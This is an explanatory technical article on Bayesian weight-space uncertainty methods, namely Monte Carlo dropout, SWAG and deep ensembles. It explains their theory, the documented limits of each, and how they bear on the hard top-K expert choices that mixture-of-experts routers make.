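# Weight-space uncertainty methods (MC dropout, SWAG and deep ensembles) and their limits for routing and other discrete decisions

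## Uncertain weights and hard choices: the background

A neural network computes its output from its input and its weights, a large set of adjustable numbers. Training normally produces one setting of the weights, although other settings might have fitted the training data about as well. Weight-space uncertainty methods run the network with many plausible settings and treat disagreement among the outputs as a sign that the training data were not enough to determine the answer. The best-known practical versions are Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG and deep ensembles, which differ in how they obtain the settings.

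Researchers designed these methods for predictions, such as the probability that a picture shows a cat. Some networks also make hard choices on the way to a prediction. In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) language model, a small component called the router sends each token (a word or part of one) to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, and leaves the rest idle. *Variational Routing* (Li and Wicker, 2026) reports that every non-proprietary model in the top fifty of the LMArena text leaderboard used this design when the paper was written. Uncertainty in the router poses a different problem from uncertainty in a prediction, because each expert must either run or stay idle.

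### The posterior and the predictive average

Bayesian statistics gives the idea of "many plausible settings" an exact meaning. It begins with a prior p(W), a probability distribution over weight settings W before any data arrive. The likelihood p(D | W) is the probability of the training data D under one setting. Bayes' theorem combines them:

p(W | D) = p(D | W) p(W) / p(D)

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over the weights after the training data have had their say. It is high for settings that fit the data and were plausible beforehand. To predict an answer y for a new input x, one averages over all of it:

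p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W) p(W | D) dW

In words: take a setting, note the probability it gives to y, weight that number by the posterior, and add up the results over every possible setting. Nobody can do this exactly for a network of useful size. The denominator p(D) is itself an integral over all the weights, of which there may be billions. So practitioners draw S complete settings W₁, …, W_S from some approximation to the posterior and average what those give:

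p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) Σₛ p(y | x, Wₛ)

Each Wₛ is a weight sample, and the result is the predictive average. If three weight samples assign an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, the predictive average is 0.6. *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, 2025), the master's thesis that preceded *Variational Routing*, presents Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG and deep ensembles as different sources of samples for this average.

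An average over S weight samples can be wrong for two reasons. With few samples the average is noisy, and for independent samples that noise shrinks in proportion to 1/√S. The samples may also come from a distribution that approximates the true posterior poorly, and drawing more of them does not correct that error. Ordinary training is the extreme case of poor approximation, because it replaces the whole posterior with a single setting of the weights.

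### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

A predictive average of 0.5 can arise in two different ways. Suppose one coin has landed heads in 5,000 of 10,000 tosses. Nobody has tossed a second coin, which came from a box holding equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins. The probability of heads on the next toss is 0.5 for both coins.

For the first coin, every plausible value of the coin's bias gives a probability of about 0.5, and another 10,000 tosses would not change that. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data and which more data of the same kind would not remove. For the second coin, half of the plausible values give 1 and half give 0, and one toss would show which is right. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited knowledge. The average is about 0.5 for both coins, but the samples are spread much more widely for the second.

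This is usually measured with entropy, which describes how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. A 50:50 answer has an entropy of 1 bit and a certain answer has none. The entropy of the predictive average counts as the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual samples counts as the aleatoric part, and the remainder counts as epistemic. The first coin has almost exactly 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and 0 bits of epistemic uncertainty, while the second has 0 bits of aleatoric and 1 bit of epistemic.

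The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model, though. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that a person who knew the full physical state of a tossed coin could predict the result better than chance, so what had looked like pure randomness becomes missing knowledge. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that more examples shrink only the epistemic part, but measuring an extra feature of each example can shrink the aleatoric part too. Gillis and Trappenberg's survey, *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), accordingly calls the split a modelling convention rather than a property of the data.

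*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) raises a more serious objection. It shows that the "epistemic" remainder in the entropy formula only estimates how far predictive uncertainty would fall with unlimited data, and that the estimate can be far off. It also notes that uncertainty about the parameters need not match uncertainty about the predictions, since many different parameter settings can produce the same prediction. The paper instead starts from a decision and the loss attached to getting it wrong, and defines uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. This definition gives the variance for guessing a number under squared error, entropy for stating probabilities under logarithmic loss, and one minus the probability of the most likely option for a choice that is simply right or wrong. It applies fairly directly to routing, because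 a router makes a choice, and a wide spread in its weights matters only as far as it affects that choice.

### What a router computes

Inside a language model each token travels as a vector u, a row of D numbers. An MoE layer has N experts and a router with a weight matrix W of D rows and N columns. (From here on, W means the router's weights unless the text says otherwise.) The router first multiplies the two:

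l = uW

This gives N scores, the logits, one for each expert. Each column of W is a kind of address for one expert, and the logit is the dot product of the token with that address. It is large when the two vectors point the same way. Next, the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one:

pᵢ = exp(lᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ)

Then comes Top-K selection. The router keeps the K experts with the highest scores and records the result in a mask z, which has a 1 for each selected expert and a 0 for each rejected one. The layer's output is the weighted sum of what the selected experts compute:

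y = Σᵢ zᵢ pᵢ Eᵢ(u)

Here Eᵢ(u) is the output of expert i. Li and Wicker use this form. In many models, including the one in Li's thesis, the router also rescales the K selected probabilities to sum to one. Some implementations select experts by their logits and apply softmax afterwards. This selects the same experts because softmax preserves the order of the scores.

The model card for IBM's *Granite-3.0-3B-A800M-Instruct* (2024), a small open model, lists 1,536-dimensional token vectors and 32 layers, each with 40 experts, 8 of which are selected for each token. A linear router with these dimensions would have 1,536 × 40 = 61,440 weights per layer, or just under 2 million of the model's 3.3 billion parameters. Those weights determine which 800 million parameters are active for a given token. There are 76,904,685 ways to select 8 experts from 40, and the model makes this selection 32 times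 for every token.

The router is therefore an attractive place to apply Bayesian methods, because storing dozens of samples of its 2 million parameters takes little memory compared with storing dozens of copies of the whole model.

### Why a hard choice differs from a prediction

A toy router with four experts and K = 2 might give a token the logits 2.0, 1.2, 1.1 and −0.5. The softmax probabilities are about 0.52, 0.23, 0.21 and 0.04, so experts 1 and 2 run. The margin, the gap between the lowest selected logit and the highest rejected one, is 0.1.

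If noise lowers the second logit by 0.04 and raises the third by 0.04, they become 1.16 and 1.14, and the same two experts run with slightly different shares. If the noise is 0.06 instead, the logits become 1.14 and 1.16, and expert 3 replaces expert 2, which is called a selection flip. The probabilities of these two experts have each changed by less than 0.02, but with rescaled weights, about 30 per cent of the layer's output now comes from a sub-network that contributed nothing before.

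*Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) proves that the selected set cannot change if every logit moves by less than half the margin, which is the gap between the lowest selected logit and the highest rejected one. Even if the selected logit falls and the rejected one rises, they cannot close the gap. This bound covers the worst case, so larger noise may also leave the set unchanged, for example when it pushes both logits in the same direction.

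In *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues describe how top-K selection divides the space of token vectors into cells with flat walls. Inside a cell, the set of experts is fixed and the layer's output varies smoothly. At a wall, where the K-th and (K+1)-th scores tie, the output jumps. They prove that a token vector drifting at random leaves its cell, with probability one, through a tie between just two experts, as in the toy example. Small changes in the router's weights move the walls instead of the token. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) shows that such changes alter the selected set only in narrow bands around the old walls, provided that token vectors do not crowd together there.

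Engineers who train MoE models by reinforcement learning have measured, more or less by accident, how many tokens sit near a routing boundary in practice. They commonly use one program to generate text and another to compute the training updates. Both load identical weights, but they round and add numbers in different orders. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, compared two such programs on Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open MoE model, using its answers to 2,048 mathematics problems. About 10 per cent of individual routing decisions differed, and 94 per cent of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, ran a similar test at 6,000 positions in text from a smaller model, Qwen1.5-MoE. The two programs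 chose different experts in an average of 3.69 of 24 layers, and their choices matched in every layer at only 8.0 per cent of positions.

Yu and colleagues also tested a dense model, which has no experts or routers. Between the two programs, 0.003 per cent of its next-token scores differed by more than 0.5, compared with 9.87 per cent of the MoE model's. Flips do not explain the whole gap, because the MoE model's scores varied about three times as much as the dense model's even at positions where all the routers agreed. Ma and colleagues provide better evidence on cause because they intervened. When they forced the second program to reuse the first one's expert selections, the divergence between the two programs' token probabilities fell by half, nearly to the level of a comparable dense model.

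This noise shows that margins are often tiny in real models, though it doesn't reflect uncertainty about the weights, which were the same in both programs. Any method that adds noise to a router's weights will therefore change the selection for some tokens, and these changes may not be negligible even when the spread in the logits looks small.

### How researchers score these methods

Four measures recur in the experiments on uncertain routers.

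- **Expected calibration error (ECE)** sorts predictions into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and actual accuracy, with larger groups counting for more.
- **Negative log-likelihood (NLL)** is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so it punishes confident mistakes heavily.
- **AUROC** is the chance that an uncertainty score ranks a random unfamiliar input above a random familiar one, with 0.5 equal to guessing.
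- **Jaccard similarity** is the number of experts two selections share, divided by the number that appear in either; if one of eight experts changes, it is 7/9, or about 0.78.

The first two measure the model's final answers, and only the last measures the selection itself. Its score depends only on stability, so a router that sent every token to the same eight experts would score a perfect 1 under any amount of noise.

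### From W to z

Weight-space methods describe uncertainty about W. Judging how firm a routing decision is requires a distribution over z, which is separated from W by a linear map, a softmax and a cut.

The order of averaging and selection can change which experts a router picks. Li's weight-space routers compute softmax probabilities for each weight sample, average them, and then select the top K experts. Suppose K = 1 and two weight samples give three experts the probabilities (0.54, 0.44, 0.02) and (0.02, 0.44, 0.54). The first sample alone would select expert 1 and the second expert 3, but the average is (0.28, 0.44, 0.28), so the router selects expert 2. Whether that is a sensible compromise depends on what the experts do. Li and Wicker, whose own method also averages before selecting, accept the discrepancy because selecting first could require running every expert that any sample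 selected, and an MoE layer is meant to run only a few.

Their objection to weight-space methods concerns an earlier step. Noise in W affects the logits only through the product uW, so it represents uncertainty about the decision indirectly, and they argue that this "may result in an undesirable uncertainty profile". They do not describe that profile or say how often it does harm. Both depend on the distribution of the noise in W, and therefore on how each method samples the weights.

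## Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout began as a remedy for overfitting. Each time a training example passes through the network, the software switches off every unit in the chosen layers with probability p, the dropout rate, and multiplies the surviving units' outputs by 1/(1 − p) to keep the average signal the same. The network learns not to lean on any single unit. Engineers normally turn dropout off when training ends, and the network then gives one fixed answer per input. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. (Some papers use p for the probability of keeping a unit. Here it always means the probability of dropping one.)

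### The algorithm

For a new input, the procedure has four steps.

1. Draw a random mask, a list with a 0 for each unit to drop and a 1 for each unit to keep.
2. Run the network with that mask and record the output.
3. Repeat with fresh masks until there are S outputs.
4. Report their average as the prediction and their standard deviation as the uncertainty.

Dropping a unit has the same effect on the next layer as setting all its outgoing weights to zero. Each dropout mask therefore gives one sample of the weights, and step 4 averages the predictions over these samples.

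Gal (2016), in *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, recommends a new mask for every input when only the average and spread of the predictions matter, because this makes the estimates less noisy. But seeing one plausible version of the whole network requires using the same mask for all inputs.

### Why anyone would call this Bayesian

The Bayesian interpretation comes from Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*. It rests on variational inference, which replaces the intractable posterior with the closest member of some simpler family of distributions q(W). Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of mismatch between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. Nobody can compute the divergence from q to the posterior directly, but minimising it is equivalent to minimising

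−E_q[log p(D | W)] + KL(q(W) ‖ p(W))

The first term is small when weights drawn from q fit the data well. The second grows as q moves away from the prior.

Gal and Ghahramani chose a family built from random zeros. In the notation used earlier for the router, each weight matrix has the form

W = diag(z) M

where M is an ordinary matrix that training adjusts and z is a list of independent zeros and ones, each of them 0 with probability p. A 0 in z wipes out one row of M, which holds all the weights leaving one unit. To estimate the first term of the objective, one draws a mask for each training example and computes the loss, which is exactly what dropout training does anyway. The second term comes out approximately as a multiple of the squared weights. Engineers already add such a penalty under the name of weight decay. So a network trained with dropout and weight decay has, on this account,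 been doing approximate Bayesian inference all along, and nobody needs to change the model to read off its uncertainty.

The argument needs several things to hold:

- The network must have dropout before every weight layer. Gal and Ghahramani prove their equivalence, which is to an approximation of a deep Gaussian process (a layered probability distribution over functions), under this condition.
- The prior must be Gaussian, and the weight decay λ must match it: λ = (1 − p)ℓ²/(2nτ). Here n is the number of training examples, τ is one over the noise variance, and a larger ℓ means a prior more tightly packed around zero.
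- The KL term has to be an approximation. A mask allows the weights only finitely many values while the Gaussian prior covers a continuum, and the exact divergence between two such distributions is infinite.
- M must have been fitted under the masks. Switching dropout on in a network trained without it falls outside the derivation.

Gal and Ghahramani demonstrated the method on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide from Mauna Loa in Hawaii. A five-layer network with ordinary dropout confidently predicted an absurd value for a date far beyond the training period. With Monte Carlo dropout, the prediction was still absurd, but the spread around it was wide. The spread depended a good deal on the network's design. For a network with a different activation function (the simple nonlinear function each unit applies), they drew bands of eight standard deviations instead of two so that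 readers could see them.

### The spread ignores the amount of data

A posterior should narrow as data accumulate. The smallest possible example shows that dropout at a fixed rate does not do this.

Take a model with one weight whose input is always 1, so that it only has to estimate a mean. The observations have noise with a standard deviation of 1, and they average 2, which is the least-squares value of the weight. Set p = 0.1. If w is the model's average output under dropout, the masks give that output a variance of w² p/(1 − p), and the expected squared error, apart from a constant, is

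(2 − w)² + w² p/(1 − p)

This is smallest at w = 2(1 − p) = 1.8, where the standard deviation across passes is 1.8 × √(0.1/0.9) = 0.6. At that weight, the model outputs 2 nine times out of ten and 0 the rest of the time.

That calculation doesn't use the number of observations, n. With a flat prior, the exact posterior has a standard deviation of 1/√n, which is 0.1 after 100 observations and 0.01 after 10,000. The dropout spread stays at 0.6, which is about right after three observations but six times too wide after 100 and sixty times too wide after 10,000.

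*Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) solves a version of this problem with d identical units instead of one. The ratio of the spread to the mean is √(p/((1 − p)d)). With 100 units and the same rate, the spread drops to about 0.067, which happens to match the exact posterior at roughly 225 observations. The model is overconfident with fewer observations and underconfident with more, because the spread depends on the width of the layer and is affected by the data only through their average.

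Their general result covers any architecture and any loss. Copying every training example a thousand times does not change the dropout distribution, because training minimises an average over the examples plus a penalty that does not depend on how many there are, and copying changes neither. Osband and colleagues concede that the lemma is "somewhat contrived", since new data normally differ from old data and can change the weights and therefore the spread. But they also trained a small nonlinear network on growing amounts of data, and its dropout spread did not settle down either. For an agent that picks actions by dropout sampling, they prove that the losses from wrong choices keep growing in proportion to time.

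Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the objection assumes a fixed penalty as well as a fixed dropout rate. The variational reading ties weight decay to 1/n, so sample size does enter the objective. In the one-weight example, however, scaling weight decay this way makes the uncertainty estimate worse. Under a standard normal prior, the model's non-zero output becomes 2n/(n + 1) instead of 2, and the spread is 0.3 times that output. The spread therefore rises from 0.3 after one observation to 0.59 after a hundred, while the exact standard deviation falls from 0.71 to 0.10.

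### Learning the dropout rate

The better reply is to stop fixing p. Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, accept that a network with a fixed rate can reduce its spread only by shrinking its weights, which it needs in order to fit the data. They call this a degeneracy. Their method trains the rate of each layer along with the weights. Gradient training cannot handle a mask that jumps between 0 and 1, so they replace it with random numbers that lie between the two and mostly close to one or the other. (The name comes from the Concrete distribution, which generates these numbers.)

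A learned rate also needs a term that Gal and Ghahramani could leave out, because it is constant when p is fixed:

−(K/n) H(p), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

K is the number of inputs to the layer. The term is lowest at p = 0.5, so it pulls the rate up, while fitting the data pulls it towards zero. Since the upward pull is divided by n, the rate falls as data accumulate, which is the behaviour Osband and colleagues found missing.

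In the one-weight example, with true zero-or-one masks and a flat prior, the objective can be minimised by hand, and the best dropout rate is p = 1/(1 + e²ⁿ). The spreads below assume that the observations average 2 at every sample size.

| Observations | Exact posterior | Dropout, p = 0.1 | Dropout, learned rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.60 | effectively 0 |

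The spread now shrinks, but far too fast. After five observations it is more than thirty times too narrow, because the family of distributions allows only two candidate weights, zero and one other value. Five observations around 2 are enough to rule out zero, which leaves a single candidate and almost no spread. The exact posterior still gives meaningful probability to a range of values, including 1.7 and 2.2.

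Larger networks can err the other way. Gal and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 units on data from a noisy straight line. The learned dropout rates began near 0.5 with 10 data points and were still between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, although the spread of the predictions fell, as it should. In tests on handwritten digits, the rates in the first two layers went to zero as the training set grew, while those in later layers changed relatively little. Larger networks had higher final rates.

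Concrete dropout performs about as well as dropout with a hand-picked rate, without the search for that rate. On a street-scene labelling task, it scored 67.4 on the standard overlap measure, compared with 67.2 for the hand-tuned version, and was somewhat better calibrated. In a simulated pendulum task, an agent using Concrete dropout earned the same reward as one with a fixed rate of 0.1, and its learned dropout rates fell as it gathered experience.

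A learned rate does respond to the amount of data, which answers the literal objection, but that doesn't mean it responds by the right amount. Osband and colleagues observe that Concrete dropout has no guarantee on how fast it converges or how far it remains from exact inference. Xu, Arias-Londoño and Godino-Llorente (2026) also point out, in *Confidence—Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis*, that the method still learns only one rate per layer, although the data may tightly constrain some weights in a layer and barely constrain others.

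### No extra doubt between clusters

Suppose the training data form two clusters with a wide gap between them. A model should ideally be less certain in the gap. Foong and colleagues prove that some dropout networks cannot express this added uncertainty, regardless of their weights, dropout rate or training method.

The theorem applies to fully connected networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units (which pass positive values through and turn negative ones into zero), with dropout on the hidden units but not on the inputs. The variance of such a network's output is a convex function of the input, so on the straight line between two points it never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at both clusters, it is at most 0.1 everywhere between them.

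The proof takes only a few lines. The first layer is not random, so each hidden unit has a fixed activation aᵢ(x), which is a linear function of the input plus a constant. The masks make the output weights vᵢ random and independent, so their variances simply add up:

Var[f(x)] = Σᵢ Var[vᵢ] · max(0, aᵢ(x))² + a constant

Each squared term is convex because it is flat on one side and curves upwards on the other, so a sum of these terms with positive coefficients is also convex. This limitation comes from the independence of the weights. If the weights could vary together, negative covariance terms could cancel some of the variance at the clusters and leave more of it in the gap.

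Exact Bayesian inference in a linear model also produces a convex variance, so convexity is not an error in itself. A router is linear, so this theorem is not evidence against using dropout there. For networks with a hidden layer, Foong and colleagues therefore checked the behavior of the exact posterior, using a slow but accurate sampling method and, separately, the exact solution for an infinitely wide network. Unlike dropout, both showed clearly higher uncertainty in the gap.

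The theorem no longer holds with two or more hidden layers. Foong and colleagues prove that, if the inputs are not dropped, some dropout network with two hidden layers can match any continuous mean and variance as closely as one likes. To test whether training finds such a network, they measured uncertainty at 300 points along a line through two clusters, using networks of several depths with 50 units per layer. Dropout was often overconfident by a factor of about ten between the clusters, and extra depth did not help. When they started from weights that already gave the right shape of uncertainty, further training on the variational objective removed it, which suggests that the objective is at least part of the cause.

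They also tested a discrete decision, choosing which example to label next. The ship propulsion data set has 11,934 examples with 14 input features. They started each model with five labelled examples, then added 50 more one at a time, each time choosing the one about which the model was most uncertain. The table gives the final test errors of dropout networks and the exact infinite-width solution, both with this method and with examples picked at random.

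| Hidden layers | Exact, most uncertain | Exact, random | Dropout, most uncertain | Dropout, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Exact uncertainty cut the error by about two thirds. Dropout uncertainty tripled it in the shallow network and made little difference in the deeper ones. Foong and colleagues say the method failed because dropout uncertainty stayed high for clusters that had already been sampled many times, as the one-weight example would suggest. The method therefore kept selecting examples from those clusters and missed others altogether. They chose this data set because they had already seen such methods fail on it, so the size of the effect is not typical. The result still shows how a poor ranking of uncertainties can lead to choices worse than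 random.

### Tests with a known posterior

In *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) compared dropout with posteriors that have an exact formula. Their regression model is a weighted sum of ten bump-shaped functions. They drew the true weights at random, generated noisy observations from them, and computed the exact posterior, which is a single ten-dimensional Gaussian.

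With ten weights there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible masks, so the dropout posterior consists of 1,024 isolated points. None of them matches the true weights, which therefore have zero probability under dropout. The KL divergence from the exact posterior to the dropout posterior is infinite, while for the fitted Gaussian approximations it ranged from about 0.8 to 4.2. The divergence for dropout was also infinite in a simpler test where the target was an eight-dimensional Gaussian.

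Any method that represents the posterior by a finite set of weight settings will score zero and infinity on these two measures, even if its predictions are excellent, so the infinities are less serious than they sound. The positions of the settings are more informative. One is the fitted weight vector, and the others are copies of it with some entries set to zero, whether the true posterior has one peak or several. Gal and Ghahramani had described their approximation as highly multimodal, meaning that it has many separate peaks, but Le Folgoc and colleagues show that the peaks are an artefact of the masks. Gal had noticed a version of this himself. With a single input and a first-layer dropout rate of 0.1, a tenth of the sampled functions are zero everywhere, and he doubted that a posterior should behave like that.

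Le Folgoc and colleagues offer another interpretation that explains much of the trouble. They treat dropout as adding an on/off switch to each weight, with a prior probability that the switch is off. Bayesian inference would use the data to update the distribution of those switches. Monte Carlo dropout fits the weights but still draws the switches from their prior, so the randomness in its predictions comes from a distribution that was never updated on the data.

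### A nearly constant spread

More recently, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) examined the predictions themselves in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*. They trained models on 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a wavy curve, leaving out the middle of the range. They compared a dropout network, which had two hidden layers of 32 units and a dropout rate of 0.15, with a Gaussian process and a Bayesian network whose weights came from a careful sampling algorithm.

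Both comparison methods gave wider intervals in the gap and beyond the ends of the data, but the dropout intervals had almost the same width everywhere. More noise in the data widened them by a similar amount in every region. In a two-dimensional version with a hole in the middle of the training data, the dropout variance stayed flat even though the network's errors inside the hole were large. The theorem of Foong and colleagues does not cover networks this deep, so the result adds to the evidence that training does not find the flexible solutions that exist in principle.

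This result is also hard to reconcile with the carbon dioxide example, where the dropout spread did widen outside the data. Gal and Ghahramani used much larger networks, and the discrepancy suggests that dropout's behaviour far from the data depends more on the architecture than on any Bayesian principle. The 2025 comparison is limited by its small networks, its fixed dropout rate and its use of different activation functions in the Bayesian and dropout networks. Djupskås and colleagues want further experiments before anyone rejects the method outright.

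One of their side results is probably the most useful in practice. Pooling the predictions of dropout networks trained from different random starting points did widen the intervals where data were scarce, and the results resembled those of the Bayesian methods even more closely when the networks were trained without dropout. Most of the useful disagreement came from training the networks separately, as deep ensembles do.

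### What the spread does measure

The spread still has a clear meaning, which is easiest to see in a single linear layer with p = 0.1. If feature j contributes cⱼ to the output, the variance across masks is

p/(1 − p) · Σⱼ cⱼ²

Suppose the output is 2. The standard deviation is 0.67 if one feature supplies all of it, and 0.067 if a hundred features supply 0.02 each. If one feature contributes 6 and another −4, the standard deviation is 2.4, because losing either would change the output a lot. So dropout measures how much the output would change if some of its features were removed.

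A wide spread across dropout masks can be a useful warning sign, since an answer that depends on one or two features, or on large features that nearly cancel, is fragile. But the spread is weak evidence about whether the training data were sufficient to determine the weights on those features. Dropout will still produce a wide spread when an output depends on a single feature whose weight ten million examples have fixed precisely.

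If a network already uses dropout, MC dropout needs no further training and no extra parameters. Gal and Ghahramani note that the variational methods they compared it with double the number of parameters. Prediction takes S passes instead of one, though they can run in parallel. When MC dropout is applied to a router's input, dropping a coordinate of the token vector shifts the logits of all the experts together.

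## SWAG: a Gaussian fitted to the path of training

SWAG records a network's weights during the last stage of training, fits a Gaussian to them and draws new weight settings from it. Monte Carlo dropout instead makes its weight samples by deleting parts of a finished network. *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (Maddox, Garipov and colleagues, 2019) introduced SWAG (SWA-Gaussian) as an extension of stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which keeps only the mean of the recorded weights.

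### From snapshots to samples

Neural networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Each step computes the loss on a small random batch of training examples and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The learning rate controls the size of the adjustment. Engineers normally lower it towards the end of training so that the weights settle, but SWAG requires the weights to keep moving.

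1. Take a trained network and continue SGD at a constant, fairly high learning rate.
2. Record a snapshot θᵢ of all the weights at regular intervals, typically once per pass through the training data.
3. Update two running averages, one of the snapshots (θ̄) and one of their squares. The second minus the square of the first gives a variance for each weight. These variances form the diagonal matrix Σ_diag.
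4. Subtract the current running mean from each snapshot, and keep the K most recent differences as the columns of a matrix D.
5. Draw as many weight samples as needed from the formula

θ̃ = θ̄ + (1/√2) Σ_diag^(1/2) z₁ + (1/√(2(K − 1))) D z₂

Here z₁ and z₂ are lists of independent standard normal numbers. z₁ has one entry for every weight, so the first random term moves each weight on its own. z₂ has only K entries, and the second random term moves all the weights together along mixtures of the K recorded directions. The covariance of the samples is

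½ Σ_diag + ½ D Dᵀ/(K − 1)

Each half contains an estimate of every weight's variance, so adding them at full strength would count it twice. The factor of ½ corrects this, but it also halves the covariances, which appear only in the second half. Suppose three snapshots of two weights are (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), with deviations measured from the final mean for simplicity. The two weights add up to 4 in every snapshot, but in SWAG's samples their sum has a standard deviation of about 0.8.

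The method stores K + 2 copies of the weights: the mean, the mean square and K deviations. For one layer's 61,440-weight router in the Granite model described earlier, SWAG with K = 20 needs about 1.35 million numbers, whereas a full covariance matrix would have 3.8 billion entries. SWAG would need 43 million numbers for all 32 routers, or 1.3 per cent of the model's parameter count.

### Why the path might resemble a posterior

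Snapshots differ because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. If the loss near a solution is shaped like a bowl, its slope pulls the weights towards the bottom while batch noise pushes them away. The weights stay close to the bottom in steep directions, where the pull is strong, and drift further in shallow ones. The posterior is also narrow in steep directions and wide in shallow ones, so the cloud of snapshots may have roughly the posterior's shape.

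A single weight is enough to show when the widths agree. Let η be the learning rate, B the batch size, h the curvature of the average loss per example, and C the variance of one example's gradient. Each step multiplies the weight's distance from the minimum by (1 − ηh) and adds noise with variance η²C/B. The variance v settles where

v = (1 − ηh)² v + η²C/B

which gives v = ηC/(Bh(2 − ηh)), or about ηC/(2Bh) for small steps. With n training examples and a flat prior, the posterior variance is 1/(nh). The two match when η is about 2B/(nC). Maddox and colleagues quote the version of this rule for many weights from earlier work by Mandt, Hoffman and Blei.

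The one-weight model from the dropout section, which estimates a mean from observations with a standard deviation of 1, has h = C = 1. The table shows the standard deviations for several settings.

| Learning rate | Batch size | Examples | Spread of SGD | Exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 | 0.023 | 0.010 |
| 0.1 | 500 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
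| 0.1 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0.023 | 0.001 |

The learning rate and batch size set the width of the Gaussian, although they are not part of the Bayesian model. As the last row shows, a hundred times more data leaves the spread unchanged unless the engineer adjusts the training settings to match, a fault SWAG shares with dropout at a fixed rate.

With many weights, the rule also requires the gradient noise to be equally strong in every direction. If the noise is proportional to the curvature, h cancels out of the formula and the snapshots spread equally far in all directions, no matter how much the posterior's width varies between directions. In standard theory, the noise is roughly proportional to the curvature near the optimum of a model that describes its data correctly.

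Maddox and colleagues examined this question using PreResNet-164, an image classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a data set of small photographs in 100 classes. They moved the weights away from the SWA mean along the main directions of the SWAG covariance and recorded how fast the loss rose. It rose more slowly along directions with more SWAG variance, which is good evidence that the path of training carries some information about the posterior's shape.

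The theory behind the width held up less well. It recommended a learning rate about ten times too large to use. It also assumes a bowl-shaped loss, but the measured curvature ranged from −272 to 3,580, and the negative values mean that the loss curves downward in some directions. Maddox and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the learning rate by the likelihood it gives on held-out data. This is practical, but it makes the width of the supposed posterior a tuning choice.

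### The number of snapshots

The matrix D covers at most K directions, but a network's weight space may have millions. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to the whole recorded path, so Maddox and colleagues expect SWAG to underestimate the variance along it. They also cite work suggesting that SGD moves mainly in the directions where predictions change fastest. If so, the missing variance may matter less. In their tests, 30 samples matched SWA's accuracy even with a low-rank covariance, but accuracy is a weak test of whether the spread is right.

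In shallow directions, where h is tiny, the measured variance can also depend on the length of the run. In the one-weight model, the effect of SGD's starting point takes about 1/(ηh) steps to fade, and recording may end long before that.

Small data sets can leave SWAG with too few snapshots to fit a Gaussian. In *A Tale of Two Variances*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on six regression data sets, using 10 to 2,000 training examples and 50 repetitions at each size. Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles and two other methods gave valid output in every case. SWAG often failed to collect enough snapshots, so Zhan and colleagues left it out of their main analysis.

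| Data set | Smallest training set at which all SWAG runs were valid |
|---|---|
| Tetouan (electricity use) | 50 |
| Synthetic | 100 |
| Protein | 100 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 200 |
| Seoul Bike | 500 |
| Make Regression | none up to 2,000 |

Some of this is probably due to the training schedule, which an engineer can change by running SGD for longer and recording the weights more often. But the other methods needed no such adjustment. The number of examples was not the only cause, since SWAG failed on Make Regression, an artificial and nearly linear problem.

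### One basin or several

SWAG can improve calibration a good deal while staying near one solution. On CIFAR-100 with the VGG-16 network, Maddox and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.187 after ordinary training and 0.040 with SWAG. Monte Carlo dropout with weight averaging reached 0.111. Weight averaging with temperature scaling reached 0.029, slightly better than SWAG, but worked poorly when the test images came from a different source than the training images. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number tuned on held-out data.

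SWAG's samples normally all come from one basin, so they are variations on one solution. If that solution gives an answer a probability of 0.9, nearby samples might give 0.88 or 0.92. A separately trained network that fits the data equally well might give 0.2. Averaging the two networks' probabilities gives 0.55, while adding a thousand more samples from the first basin would leave SWAG's average near 0.9.

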